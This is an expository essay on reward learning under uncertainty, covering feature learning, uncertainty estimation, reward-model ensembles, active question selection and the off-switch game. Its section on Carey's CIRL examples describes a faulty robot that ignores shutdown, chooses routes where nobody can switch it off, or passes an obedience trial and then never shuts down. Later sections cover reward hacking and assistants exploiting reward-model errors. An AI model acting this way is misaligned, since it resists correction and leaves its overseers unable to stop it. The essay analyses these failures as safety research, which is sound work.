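Russell's advice to give some probability to every logically possible preference does not help a robot that cannot represent water. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of his book, reports a further proposal that the machine should be able to add previously unknown features as it goes along. The reviewer considers this a partial answer and says it would have to happen "somehow".

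Roboticists have since achieved this in simple cases. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a robot that cannot explain a person's correction asks her to teach it the missing feature. She moves the robot from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from right beside her body to well away from it. The robot trains a small neural network whose output falls along that path and adds it to its reward function as a new feature. On a real robot arm and in a simulated user study, this took less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward function from demonstrations. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), which extends the method, participants found the teaching intuitive and taught good features.

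In the terrain example, the repair would start when someone rates a pond at −5 and the robot detects that this is nearly six standard deviations from its prediction. A person then teaches the robot to recognise water. If the robot treats the rating as its only evidence about water, its estimate becomes −2.5 and its standard deviation rises, as it should, from 0.20 to 0.71.

If water had been worth −1, a single rating of −1 would not have stood out, because the robot expects about one in 36 ratings of grass to be that low or lower. The robot would have needed several such ratings to detect that something was wrong. And if the ponds all lay beside roads, it might have attributed the low ratings to the roads, much as the arm did with the laptop. So Russell's reply works for features that people have had occasion to bring up, provided that nothing the robot already represents explains what they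 did. It does not make the robot unsure about a feature that has never come up, which is the uncertainty that was supposed to make it ask.

### Errors that instructions cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a robot learns everything it is supposed to about a person and still goes wrong. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a formal setting in which a person and a robot both work towards the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

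In Carey's game the reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can infer θ from what the person tells it to do. One option is always worth 1. The other is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the second option as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot values that option at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes it whatever the person says, even if it knows θ perfectly. The error and θ = 1 coincide 5 per cent of the time, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the person's best possible average to about −1.

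An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects 0 from shutting down and at least 2 from continuing. If designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe option, switch off any robot that disobeys, and average 0.9. This fails, however, if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can switch it off. The faulty robot takes that route because it expects people to press the switch occasionally by mistake.

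Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, robots without the error shut down as well and the person gains nothing. If it exactly equals what the robot would otherwise expect, whether the robot accepts the switch depends on trivial details, such as whether avoiding it would bring a slight gain or a slight loss.

The average is disastrous because of the payoffs Carey chose. If the loss were 10 instead of 50, the person could still average 0.95, but the faulty robot would ignore her just as often. Earlier theorems by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues showed that a robot does no harm on average by overriding instructions if its posterior is correct. The sign error makes the posterior incorrect, so the theorems don't apply here.

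Another of Carey's examples defeats a check similar to the arm's. Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period, then act on its own judgement only if its model had predicted the person's choices well. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. The person chooses the good action every time, and the robot counts each choice as correctly predicted. It passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. No test of fit would detect the missing distinction, because the model appears to fit the person's choices perfectly.

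Carey argues that these theorems guarantee safety only if a system is uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can do Bayesian reasoning on that scale. He would rather have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL but does not design one.

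### How networks estimate their own uncertainty

Calculating the terrain robot's posterior means inverting a three-by-three matrix. The equivalent calculation is infeasible for a modern network, which can have billions of weights, so engineers approximate it. The usual approximations can be too confident about inputs unlike the training data, even when the model omits nothing relevant.

To build an ensemble, an engineer trains several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting weights, and uses the spread of their answers as the uncertainty. Suppose five simple models, each with one weight per terrain, learn from ratings of road and grass. No rating involves water, so training doesn't change the water weights or their spread. If the engineer drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ensemble's uncertainty about water is about 0.05. If each model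 trained on its own random resample of the ratings, the uncertainty about road would be about 0.10, twice the uncertainty about water, which the ensemble has never seen. Weight decay, a routine technique that pulls weights towards zero, would shrink the uncertainty about water further. In a deep network, training on road and grass would also shift the answers for water, but nothing in that training would make the networks' answers for water differ.

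**Last-layer methods.** Another approach is to train one network, freeze all of it except the last layer, and do Bayesian inference on that layer alone. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces a version called Bayesian REX. It compresses each screen of an Atari game into 64 numbers and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. The network learns the compression from tasks such as predicting the next screen and working out which action the player took. A sampling algorithm then draws many sets of weights in proportion to how well they explain a ranking of demonstrations. Because each screen's 64 numbers stay fixed, the algorithm has to add them up over each demonstration only once. It draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian methods would need more than ten hours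 for a single sample.

Uncertainty about a new screen works as it did for the terrain robot, with the 64 learned numbers in place of road, grass and water. If the frozen network gives a strange screen the same numbers as a familiar one, the posterior uncertainty about the reward is the same for both. If it gives the strange screen numbers close to zero, the posterior puts almost all its probability on a reward close to zero.

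Brown and colleagues tested the posterior over reward functions on a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, this policy scores zero but survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out. Its average total under the learned rewards was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best real policy in the test. But the posterior also indicated that the policy was risky. Five percent of the sampled reward functions gave it a total below −1,557, while the 5th percentile for the best real policy was 31.5.

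Much of that warning came from the length of the game. Per step, the gap between the average and the 5th percentile was only about twice as large for the idle policy as for the best real one. In Breakout, where the idle policy never releases the ball, its gap per step was smaller than that of the best partly trained policy. The idle policy's 5th percentile was 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak policy that did play. The strongest warning, a 5th percentile of −370, was for a policy that scored 401. Brown and colleagues explain that the best demonstration scored only 32, so the learner had never seen anyone hit the top layers of bricks.

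The posterior therefore widened for one unfamiliar way of playing but hardly at all for another. Two more ranked demonstrations, one from each policy, corrected both judgements. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, a later summary of his research, Brown (2025) describes the method as the first practical way to automatically detect reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on a learned reward without doing what people wanted. The Beam Rider result supports that description better than the Breakout result does.

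A **Laplace approximation** finds the best-fitting weights, measures how quickly the fit gets worse on either side of them, and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution of matching width. The result is exact for the terrain robot, but it can be badly wrong when the posterior is lopsided, as it is when the evidence comes from avoidance. Suppose a robot's prior for an unvisited tile is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the robot sees three detours worth −2 each, with β at 1. The exact posterior gives an 18 per cent chance that the tile is worth less than −15. The Laplace approximation, which has its peak at −5.9 and a standard deviation of 3.8, gives 0.9 per cent.

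In variational methods, the engineer picks a simple family of distributions, often normal ones, and adjusts its parameters to balance explaining the data against staying close to the prior. Staying close to the prior keeps the uncertainty wide where there are no data. But a computer can enforce this closeness only at the states where it evaluates the distribution, and in a large environment those are a small sample.

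Some of these methods relate the rewards at different states using a kernel, a function that gives the correlation between any two inputs. With the common radial basis function kernel, the correlation falls from 0.61 at a distance of one unit to 0.01 at three. If water is three units from grass, the 25 ratings of grass leave the standard deviation of water's reward at 1. If a learned network has placed water a tenth of a unit from grass, the same ratings reduce it to 0.22. The standard deviation depends on distance inside the network, which may have little to do with how different grass and water are to people.

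Better approximation alone would not solve this. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. It found that the kernels of several common designs give uncertainties that do not track where the training data lie. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly. As with the correlated prior for road and water, the agent's confidence comes from assumptions made before it saw any data.

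### A test of calibration

A learner is well calibrated if the ranges it gives contain the truth as often as it claims. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested this for rewards in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their variational method, QVIRL, uses a network to estimate the total future reward of each action, with a standard deviation and correlations between actions. It then derives the reward of each state from these estimates.

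The test used 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares. In each, a simulated expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so the learner saw the expert on at most 25 squares. Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL, an earlier variational method, and with ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that served as the reference.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval |
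|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% |

AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time. It keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of future reward, and tying the two makes the distribution too narrow. The engineer has to choose how strong the tie is. In a separate gridworld of nine squares, one choice shrank the standard deviation to less than 0.2 in five squares where it should have been between 40 and 64. A stronger tie reduced it almost to zero in eight squares, and a weaker one left the prior nearly unchanged.

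QVIRL's 90.1 per cent shows that a fast approximation can be about as well calibrated as careful sampling, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers drew the true rewards from the learner's prior and gave the learner the expert's actual β, so nothing was misspecified. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior would also have scored about 90 per cent. QVIRL did learn from the demonstrations, since its policies earned 70.8 on a scale where random behaviour earns 0 and the best possible policy earns 100. The 90.1 per cent is also an average over all the squares, so QVIRL could be overconfident on some and underconfident on others.

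In the gridworlds, QVIRL's training compared the reward distribution with the prior on every square, including those the expert never visited. This is impossible in larger environments, such as Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) or games played from raw pixels, so there the method makes the comparison only at the states it is given. Bajgar and colleagues warn that the posterior "is trained only where data are provided", and point out that uncertainty is most useful where the expert did not go. They therefore recommend adding non-expert states, which can come from the learner's own trial runs, recordings of other behaviour or random sampling.

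These extra states need no ratings or demonstrations, so they take little effort to add, and training can use them to keep the learner uncertain in places where nobody has shown it what to do. But they have to come from the designer or from the robot's trial runs. A designer who never thought of water will not include states with water in them, and trial runs will help only if the robot happens to reach a pond and its sensors can tell the pond from a lawn.

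### Reward models for language models

A chat assistant's reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. The approximations above and their weaknesses apply to it too. Developers can train several reward models with less compute by starting each from the same pretrained network, but then all of them initially represent the same responses as similar.

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles of reward models far smaller than current systems. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. Selecting responses for high scores from a single small model eventually lowered their scores from the large one. Penalising responses for disagreement within an ensemble of small models greatly reduced this problem, so the disagreement helped identify where the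 small models were wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models that performed equally well on familiar data could give very different scores once training against one of them had changed an assistant's responses. Disagreement rose under that distribution shift. This disagreement was more useful when the ensemble's members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in later adaptation, as one would expect if shared pretraining leads to shared mistakes. Even the more varied ensembles did not stop assistants from exploiting errors that all members shared. For example, if every member has learned to favour long answers, they will agree in scoring a long, useless answer highly.

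Both studies judged the ensembles mainly by the quality of the resulting responses, not by how well calibrated the ensembles were. Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble can improve responses overall and still leave the ensemble confidently wrong about some of the requests where asking a question would have helped most.

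## Choosing which questions to ask

In active reward learning, an agent with a posterior over reward functions chooses which ratings, comparisons or demonstrations to request, rather than relying on whatever evidence people happen to provide. It scores each question it could ask by how useful the answer is likely to be, and asks the one with the highest score. It then uses the answer to update its posterior and scores the questions again. If the agent is unsure mainly about novel situations, most of its questions should be about those situations.

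Suppose the delivery robot has 100 ratings of road, 25 of grass and none of water, and can request one more. A common way to score each possible request is by expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty from the answer. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fully reliable answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For this robot, the expected gain from a rating is ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the robot's variance for that terrain and σ² is the variance of the rating error. The gain is 0.007 bits for road, 0.027 for grass and 0.5 for water, so the robot asks about water. After one answer, water's score falls to 0.29 bits, and it stays above grass's score until the robot has 25 ratings of each.

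The scores are only as reliable as the posterior used to compute them. If the designer's prior correlates road and water at 0.9, water's starting score is 0.13 bits instead of 0.5. If the camera registers water as grass, the starting score is 0.027 bits, and a question about a pond scores no higher than one about a lawn.

### Unpredictable answers and informative ones

Bajgar and colleagues compare several scores that an agent can use to choose which demonstrations to request. The agent names a state, and a person shows what they would do from there. Action entropy (Kweon and colleagues, 2023) measures how unpredictable the person's action is. Policy entropy (Lopes and colleagues, 2009) measures how unsure the agent is about the probability of each action. Regret is how much the agent's policy loses compared with the best possible one, and value-at-risk (Daniel Brown and colleagues, 2018)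 is the regret that the agent is, say, 95 per cent sure not to exceed.

Bajgar and colleagues add two versions of expected information gain (EIG). Reward-EIG measures how much a demonstration would reveal about the reward function, and PAC-EIG measures how much it would reveal about whether the agent's planned actions are good enough.

The table applies all five scores to three invented states, with β set to 2. In the first, the jail, no action makes a difference. In the second, the agent knows which action is best but not by how much. In the third, it does not know which action is best.

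| Score | Jail: five equally good actions | Best action known, ahead by 0.4 or 1.5 points | Best action unknown: left (80%) or right (20%), ahead by 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 2.32 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.78 bits |
| Policy entropy | 0 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Value-at-risk of regret | 0 points | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| Reward-EIG | 0 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.50 bits |
| PAC-EIG | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 bits |

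To act well, an agent should ask about the last state. If it chooses questions by action entropy, it asks about the jail instead, because a choice among five equally likely actions is the hardest to predict. Every reward function gives each of those actions the same one-in-five chance, so the answer doesn't change the posterior. The scores therefore stay the same, and the agent keeps asking about the jail.

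Bajgar and colleagues tested this case on a small grid with a known goal, three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a jail in one corner. A learner using action entropy chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Both versions of information gain led to the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random versions of the task. On a larger grid without a jail, the learner using action entropy still made little progress after about 50 questions, because it kept choosing states where several actions were about equally good.

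Information gain avoids the trap by subtracting the noise. If a is the person's action and r the reward function, the gain is

I = H(a) − E[H(a | r)]

where H, the entropy, measures unpredictability. The term H(a) is how unpredictable the action is now, and E[H(a | r)] is how unpredictable it would remain, on average, if the agent knew the reward. In the jail both are 2.32 bits and the gain is zero. This is the distinction between doubt and noise from the table-setting example, turned into a rule for choosing questions.

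An agent that uses policy entropy to choose its questions asks about the middle state, where it already knows what to do. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this failure with a person who takes the better action either 99.97 or 99.9994 per cent of the time. But in their experiments they sorted these probabilities into ten buckets, and buckets of equal width would treat the two figures as the same. With such buckets, the failure occurs only when the probabilities are less extreme, like those in the table.

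Value-at-risk fails more subtly, because it can select a state where most of the possible loss comes from a later state. Suppose a robot may start at either of two junctions, and the first leads to the second. One turn at the first junction is worth +2 and the other −2. At the second, the turns are worth +10 and −10. The robot doesn't know which turn is which at either junction. With a discount factor of 0.9, it could lose up to 22 points from the first junction and 20 from the second, so a robot using value-at-risk asks about the first. A correct answer there lowers the average regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a correct answer about the second junction would lower it to 1.

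Information gain handles this example only a little better. With β at 1, it gives the first junction 0.87 bits and the second 1.00, and they differ only because people make fewer errors when the options are further apart in value. A bit counts the same whether it settles a choice worth 4 points or 20. In the gridworld tests, value-at-risk remained a strong competitor, roughly matching both versions of information gain when the agent could start anywhere.

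### Asking until the policy is good enough

PAC-EIG is named after the probably approximately correct (PAC) condition, which an agent can check against its own posterior. A policy meets this condition if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average return is within ε of the best possible.

Choosing questions to reduce the agent's uncertainty about its regret can overlook useful ones. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the agent does not know which of the two is which. Gambling on one of them averages −25, so the agent takes the safe action and knows that its regret is exactly 50 points. No answer could make it more certain of that figure, so this criterion gives the state a score of zero, although a single demonstration would show the agent how to gain the 50 points.

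PAC-EIG compares the planned action with each alternative separately. The planned action is either at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least that much. The agent picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about these comparisons. The planned action in each state is the one most likely to be best. The agent uses this policy only to score questions. Acting on it would be reckless, since in the example it would risk −100.

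The proof that PAC-EIG eventually succeeds has three steps, illustrated here with values from one of the experiments. That experiment used a grid with 100 states and five actions (four directions and staying put), with β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε = δ = 0.1.

If no policy yet meets the condition, any policy the agent plans has more than a 10 per cent chance of losing at least 0.1. A loss that large requires a mistake worth at least 0.01 in some state, so with 100 states, at least one must have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a mistake.

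In that state there is also at least a one-in-five chance that the planned action is best. A Boltzmann-rational person would choose differently in the two cases, so their choice carries some information. On average, it carries at least δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / [4A²(A − 1)³S], where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With the values above, this bound is about 0.35 billionths of a bit.

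The agent's uncertainty about all its comparisons is finite, at most about 3,170 bits here. If every question removes at least the minimum on average, the agent must reach the condition after an expected number of questions no greater than

4 ln 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²]

For this grid, the limit is about 9 trillion questions. With four actions instead of five it would be about 1.5 trillion.

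In practice, a variant of PAC-EIG needed about 50 questions to reach zero regret and meet the PAC condition on 16 random grids of this kind, each with two possible starting states. The variant gives more weight to states that the agent's policy visits often, and the theorem does not cover it. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did about as well as Reward-EIG and value-at-risk, both of which did worse than the weighted version.

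Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. It is useful in practice because it rules out failures like the jail, where an agent keeps asking forever without learning. But it holds only if the posterior is accurate and people err as the Boltzmann rule predicts.

They describe the result as the first guarantee of its kind for noisy demonstrations. Melo and Lopes also claimed the first bounds on the number of questions in an earlier paper, *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the expert also makes mistakes. Their setting is narrower, with a finite list of candidate reward functions and an expert whose possible mistakes in a given state are all equally likely.

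### Learning the reward and learning a policy

PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG can favor quite different questions. In the earlier example of a tile worth −10 or −20, a robot with a detour worth −2 should avoid the tile either way, so no further question is useful under PAC-EIG. Under Reward-EIG, a demonstration that separates the two values is still useful. Watching someone whose only detour is worth −15 would yield about 0.94 bits of information, because they would probably cross a −10 tile and avoid a −20 one. Watching someone with a detour worth −2 would yield only about 0.0002 bits.

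In the grids with two starting states, the weighted PAC-EIG found better policies than Reward-EIG because it ignored states that hardly affected performance. In the grids where the agent could start anywhere, asking about the reward and asking about the policy worked about equally well for both purposes.

Which is better depends on whether the environment will change. If the short detour closes, the robot needs to know whether the tile is worth −10 or −20, and PAC-EIG gave it no reason to find out. The weighted version leaves the robot uncertain about even more, because it gives little weight to places the robot seldom goes. An agent that asks only what its present task requires will know less about the reward after a distribution shift. But if its posterior is accurate, it can remain uncertain about what it never asked, and so still have a reason to ask when the shift comes.

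### Inventing situations to ask about

Bajgar and colleagues assume that the agent knows everything about its environment except the reward, so it has a complete list of states and can request a demonstration from any of them. A robot in a real house has no such list. It could wait to ask until it meets something new, but by then it may already have made a harmful mistake, such as driving into a pond.

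Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical situations for people to judge. It first learns a generative model of the environment from recordings of random behaviour, with no human input. The model can produce new sequences of events and estimate how likely each one is. ReQueST then composes hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

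Each round produces four kinds of hypothetical. The first maximises disagreement among the four networks. The second shows what the networks predict to be very good, so the person can catch mistakes that an agent would exploit. The third shows what they predict to be very bad, because unsafe events are rare in ordinary data. The fourth is as different as possible from everything already labelled.

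Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. In training, the agent always started in the corner near the goal and rarely went near the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. After training with ReQueST, the networks recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. With comparison methods, which used only questions about behaviour in the training environment, the networks recognised no unsafe states and the agents fell into the trap 75 per cent of the time.

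The hypotheticals also exposed a false extrapolation. The early demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the networks predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. ReQueST showed the simulated user positions beyond the goal, and the user labelled them neutral. This removed the error before any agent could act on it.

ReQueST helped in this task, and in another that trained on the handwritten digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, because the test differed from training. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the two tests under training conditions, ReQueST did about as well as the comparison methods or worse. Questions about remote possibilities take up human effort that could be spent on ordinary cases. In a car-racing game, however, ReQueST did better than the comparison methods even though training and test conditions were the same, mostly because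 their questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road.

Hypotheticals also become harder to judge as they become less realistic. For each kind, ReQueST looks for the sequence τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how well the sequence serves its purpose and p is its probability under the generative model. A small λ allows stranger questions. In the navigation task, λ had to be zero because the trap was so far from ordinary experience. An intermediate value worked best in the digit task. In the car-racing game, the most realistic questions worked best, and less constrained ones produced sequences of images that made no sense.

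These successes depended on a generative model that could already represent the novel cases. For the digits, Reddy and colleagues trained the model on all ten, including the five that were supposed to be new. For the navigation task, they wrote it by hand, and it could place the agent anywhere on the map. Under those conditions, ReQueST can collect people's judgments of situations nobody has visited. But it can't generate a query about a pond if its model can't produce one, so the problem of the missing feature remains, in the generative model instead of the reward function.

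### Questions that people can answer

Reddy and colleagues' experiments used simulated users who knew the true reward, so they labelled the strangest cases as accurately as the ordinary ones. Real people may have no settled view about a situation they have never considered, or may misunderstand what they are shown.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) addresses part of this problem. In its example, an autonomous car estimates that its owner prefers to merge at somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. It could split the range by asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but hardly anyone could tell these apart. If her reward falls by one point for each mile an hour away from her preferred speed, and β is 1, her answer would provide about 0.007 bits of information. Asking her to choose between 22 and 28 would provide about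 0.76 bits.

An established score called volume removal rates the two questions equally, because the possible answers to each are equally likely in advance. Bıyık and colleagues prove that it rates a comparison between two identical options just as highly. Information gain gives identical options a score of zero, and it favours questions where the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can answer easily.

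In user studies, 15 participants compared pairs of behaviours by a simulated car and pairs by a simulated throwing robot, and 12 compared pairs of movements by a real robot arm. In all three tasks, participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart.

People do not always answer easy questions correctly. The nearest measurement of human error is in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024). Eleven people demonstrated a gridworld task and a driving task, following a reward function that they were given or designed themselves. On average, 14 per cent of their gridworld demonstrations and 8 per cent of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal, although both tasks were simple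 and ordinary and had an explicit objective. Neither this study nor Bıyık and colleagues' measured how often people are right about unfamiliar situations.

A robot that overestimates people's reliability on strange cases will give their answers too much weight. Suppose it starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question and assumes that people answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. It then expects 0.71 bits of information from an answer. If people are right only 70 per cent of the time on such cases, an answer provides only 0.12 bits on average. After three people give the same answer, the robot will be 99.99 per cent sure of it, when it should be only 93 per cent sure. These figures assume that people err independently, but they will not if a strange picture misleads everyone in the same way.

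Information gain does not correct for this by itself. It accounts for how hard it is to choose between options of similar value, but the usual choice model applies the same β to familiar and bizarre scenes. Bıyık and colleagues show how to estimate reliability separately for each person. A robot that asks about novel situations would also need to estimate it for each kind of situation, which it could do only by asking questions whose answers it can check. Until it has those estimates, using a lower β for hypotheticals far from ordinary experience would be a reasonable precaution. The robot would then learn less from each answer to such questions and rate them as less valuable.

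The same considerations apply to choosing which pairs of responses people compare to train a chat assistant's reward model. When two responses are paraphrases of each other, the rater's choice is hard to predict, but learning it would teach the model almost nothing. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a better guide than unpredictability, since the members should agree that the paraphrases are about equally good. But disagreement won't reveal mistakes that every member shares, such as scoring long answers too highly. Developers might discover these mistakes by also sending raters some randomly chosen pairs.

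### Demonstrations before comparisons

A comparison between two options can provide at most one bit of information, and the robot needs a somewhat informative posterior over rewards to choose a good one. A demonstration can provide much more information, but the robot has little control over what it reveals. Bıyık and colleagues combine the two in DemPref. A person first gives one or a few demonstrations, and the robot then asks for comparisons to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

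They argue that starting with the demonstration yields at least as much information as starting with the questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen it can choose better questions. The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because DemPref picks each question without planning the later ones, and a series of individually best questions isn't always the best series. In simulations with 100 random reward functions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

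Whether a simulated robot received a demonstration mattered more than when it received one. From one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the robot learned as much as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 in a reaching task. Three demonstrations instead of one helped further in driving and landing but slowed learning in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give. Poor demonstrations concentrated the robot's belief on the wrong reward functions, and it then needed comparisons to correct that belief.

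A study with 15 participants and a real robot arm shows that comparisons can help when the situation changes. Participants taught the arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle, using either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then performed the task in new arrangements. In one, the obstacle was closer, and many of the robots taught by demonstrations alone did not try to reach the goal because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

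Participants thought the robots taught with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that method for future use. They did not find it easier, partly because the robot needed about 45 seconds to work out each question. Bıyık and colleagues used volume removal to choose the questions in this study, and one participant complained that it was hard to tell what the comparisons were about.

### Deciding when to stop

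Every question takes somebody's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore score each question by its information gain minus a cost. They show that if the goal is to maximize this score, the robot should stop asking when even the best question has a negative score.

If the human effort of giving a rating is treated as equivalent to 0.05 bits, the delivery robot stops asking about water after 13 ratings. Suppose it later comes across sand, which it can tell from the other terrains but has no ratings for. The score for sand is 0.5 bits, so asking is worthwhile again. Local confidence is meant to work this way, but the robot must keep scoring questions after it has stopped asking them. Someone must also decide how many bits justify the effort of a rating, and that threshold doesn't account for how much is at stake on sand.

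Trinh and colleagues base the decision on performance instead. Their robot samples many reward functions from its posterior and calculates how much its current policy would lose under each. It expresses this loss, called regret, as a share of what a random policy would lose, so 0 means no regret and 1 means no better than acting at random. It stops requesting demonstrations when it is confident that the regret is below a chosen threshold in at least 95 per cent of cases. To allow for sampling error, it uses a regret slightly above the 95th percentile. With 1,000 samples, it would use roughly the 960th smallest instead of the 950th.

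In the study with eleven participants, the threshold was 0.3. The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in the gridworld and 25 per cent in the driving task. A robot that stopped once its policy had stabilised needed demonstrations in 45 and 69 per cent of states, and one that tested itself on held-out demonstrations needed 64 and 60 per cent. Participants rated the policies learned by Trinh and colleagues' method slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

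Earlier formulas that guarantee low regret without using a posterior require far more demonstrations. Of the two that Trinh and colleagues calculated, the less demanding requires about 180,000 for a threshold of 0.3. As with PAC-EIG, the worst-case guarantee is of little use for deciding when to stop, and the useful estimate depends on the posterior being right.

The method tolerated some human error. In simulations, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough demonstrations less than 5 per cent of the time, as long as fewer than about a fifth of the demonstrations were flawed. Error rates in the user study were below that level, but people demonstrating in unfamiliar conditions might exceed it. When the robot used value-at-risk to choose the states, it needed about 13 per cent fewer demonstrations than when the simulated demonstrator picked them at random.

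The decision to stop applies only to the environment for which the robot calculated its regret. A robot that has laid tables for right-handed diners can correctly report that it has seen enough and still be evenly split about where to put a left-handed guest's fork. It can discover this in advance only if it includes such a guest in the calculation. Otherwise, it has to repeat the calculation when the guest arrives.

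## Asking for help while operating

The robot already has a fork in its hand when the left-handed guest sits down. It can follow its best guess or ask a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that tells it what to do or takes over for a while. If it asks, it has to do so early enough to get the answer before it makes a mistake, because an answer is less useful afterward and may be no use at all if the mistake is permanent.

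### When an answer is worth its cost

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the decision to three options. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The action is worth U to the person, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U. Russell's hotel booking is an example of this game.

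A person who never errs stops the action exactly when U is negative. Compared with acting at once, asking gains the average loss that the person prevents. Compared with switching off, it gains the average benefit that the person lets through. The advantage of asking over the better of the two is therefore

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

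Suppose an action is worth +1 if it goes well and −5 if it goes badly. The robot estimates a 1 in 10 chance of the bad outcome in a novel situation and a 1 in 1,000 chance in a familiar one.

| | Novel situation | Familiar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is worth −5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Value of acting at once | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| Value of asking someone who never errs | 0.9 | 0.999 |
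| Gain from asking | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Human error rate at which the gain disappears | 36% | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that the person makes the wrong call with the same probability e whether the action is good or bad. In the novel situation, asking is then worth 0.9(1 − e) − 0.5e, or 0.9 − 1.4e. This falls to 0.4, the value of acting without asking, when e is about 0.36. Someone who errs once in a hundred decisions is worth asking about the novel action but not about the familiar one. The same is true if asking lowers the value by 0.01 because it takes the person's time and annoys them.

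People rarely make both kinds of error equally often. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, the person would wrongly stop the good action 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 0.7 per cent of the time, and asking would be worth 0.65. The gain from asking disappears when β falls to about 0.26, where the person stops the good action 44 per cent of the time and allows the bad one 22 per cent.

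The Boltzmann rule assumes that people notice large stakes, but in a novel situation they may not. If someone sees no danger and allows everything, asking is worth exactly as much as acting, and the robot loses only the time it spent asking. Needless vetoes do more damage, because each one stops the robot from taking a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

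Waiting is useful only if the person's decision depends on U. If the robot models the off switch as being triggered at random, regardless of U, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

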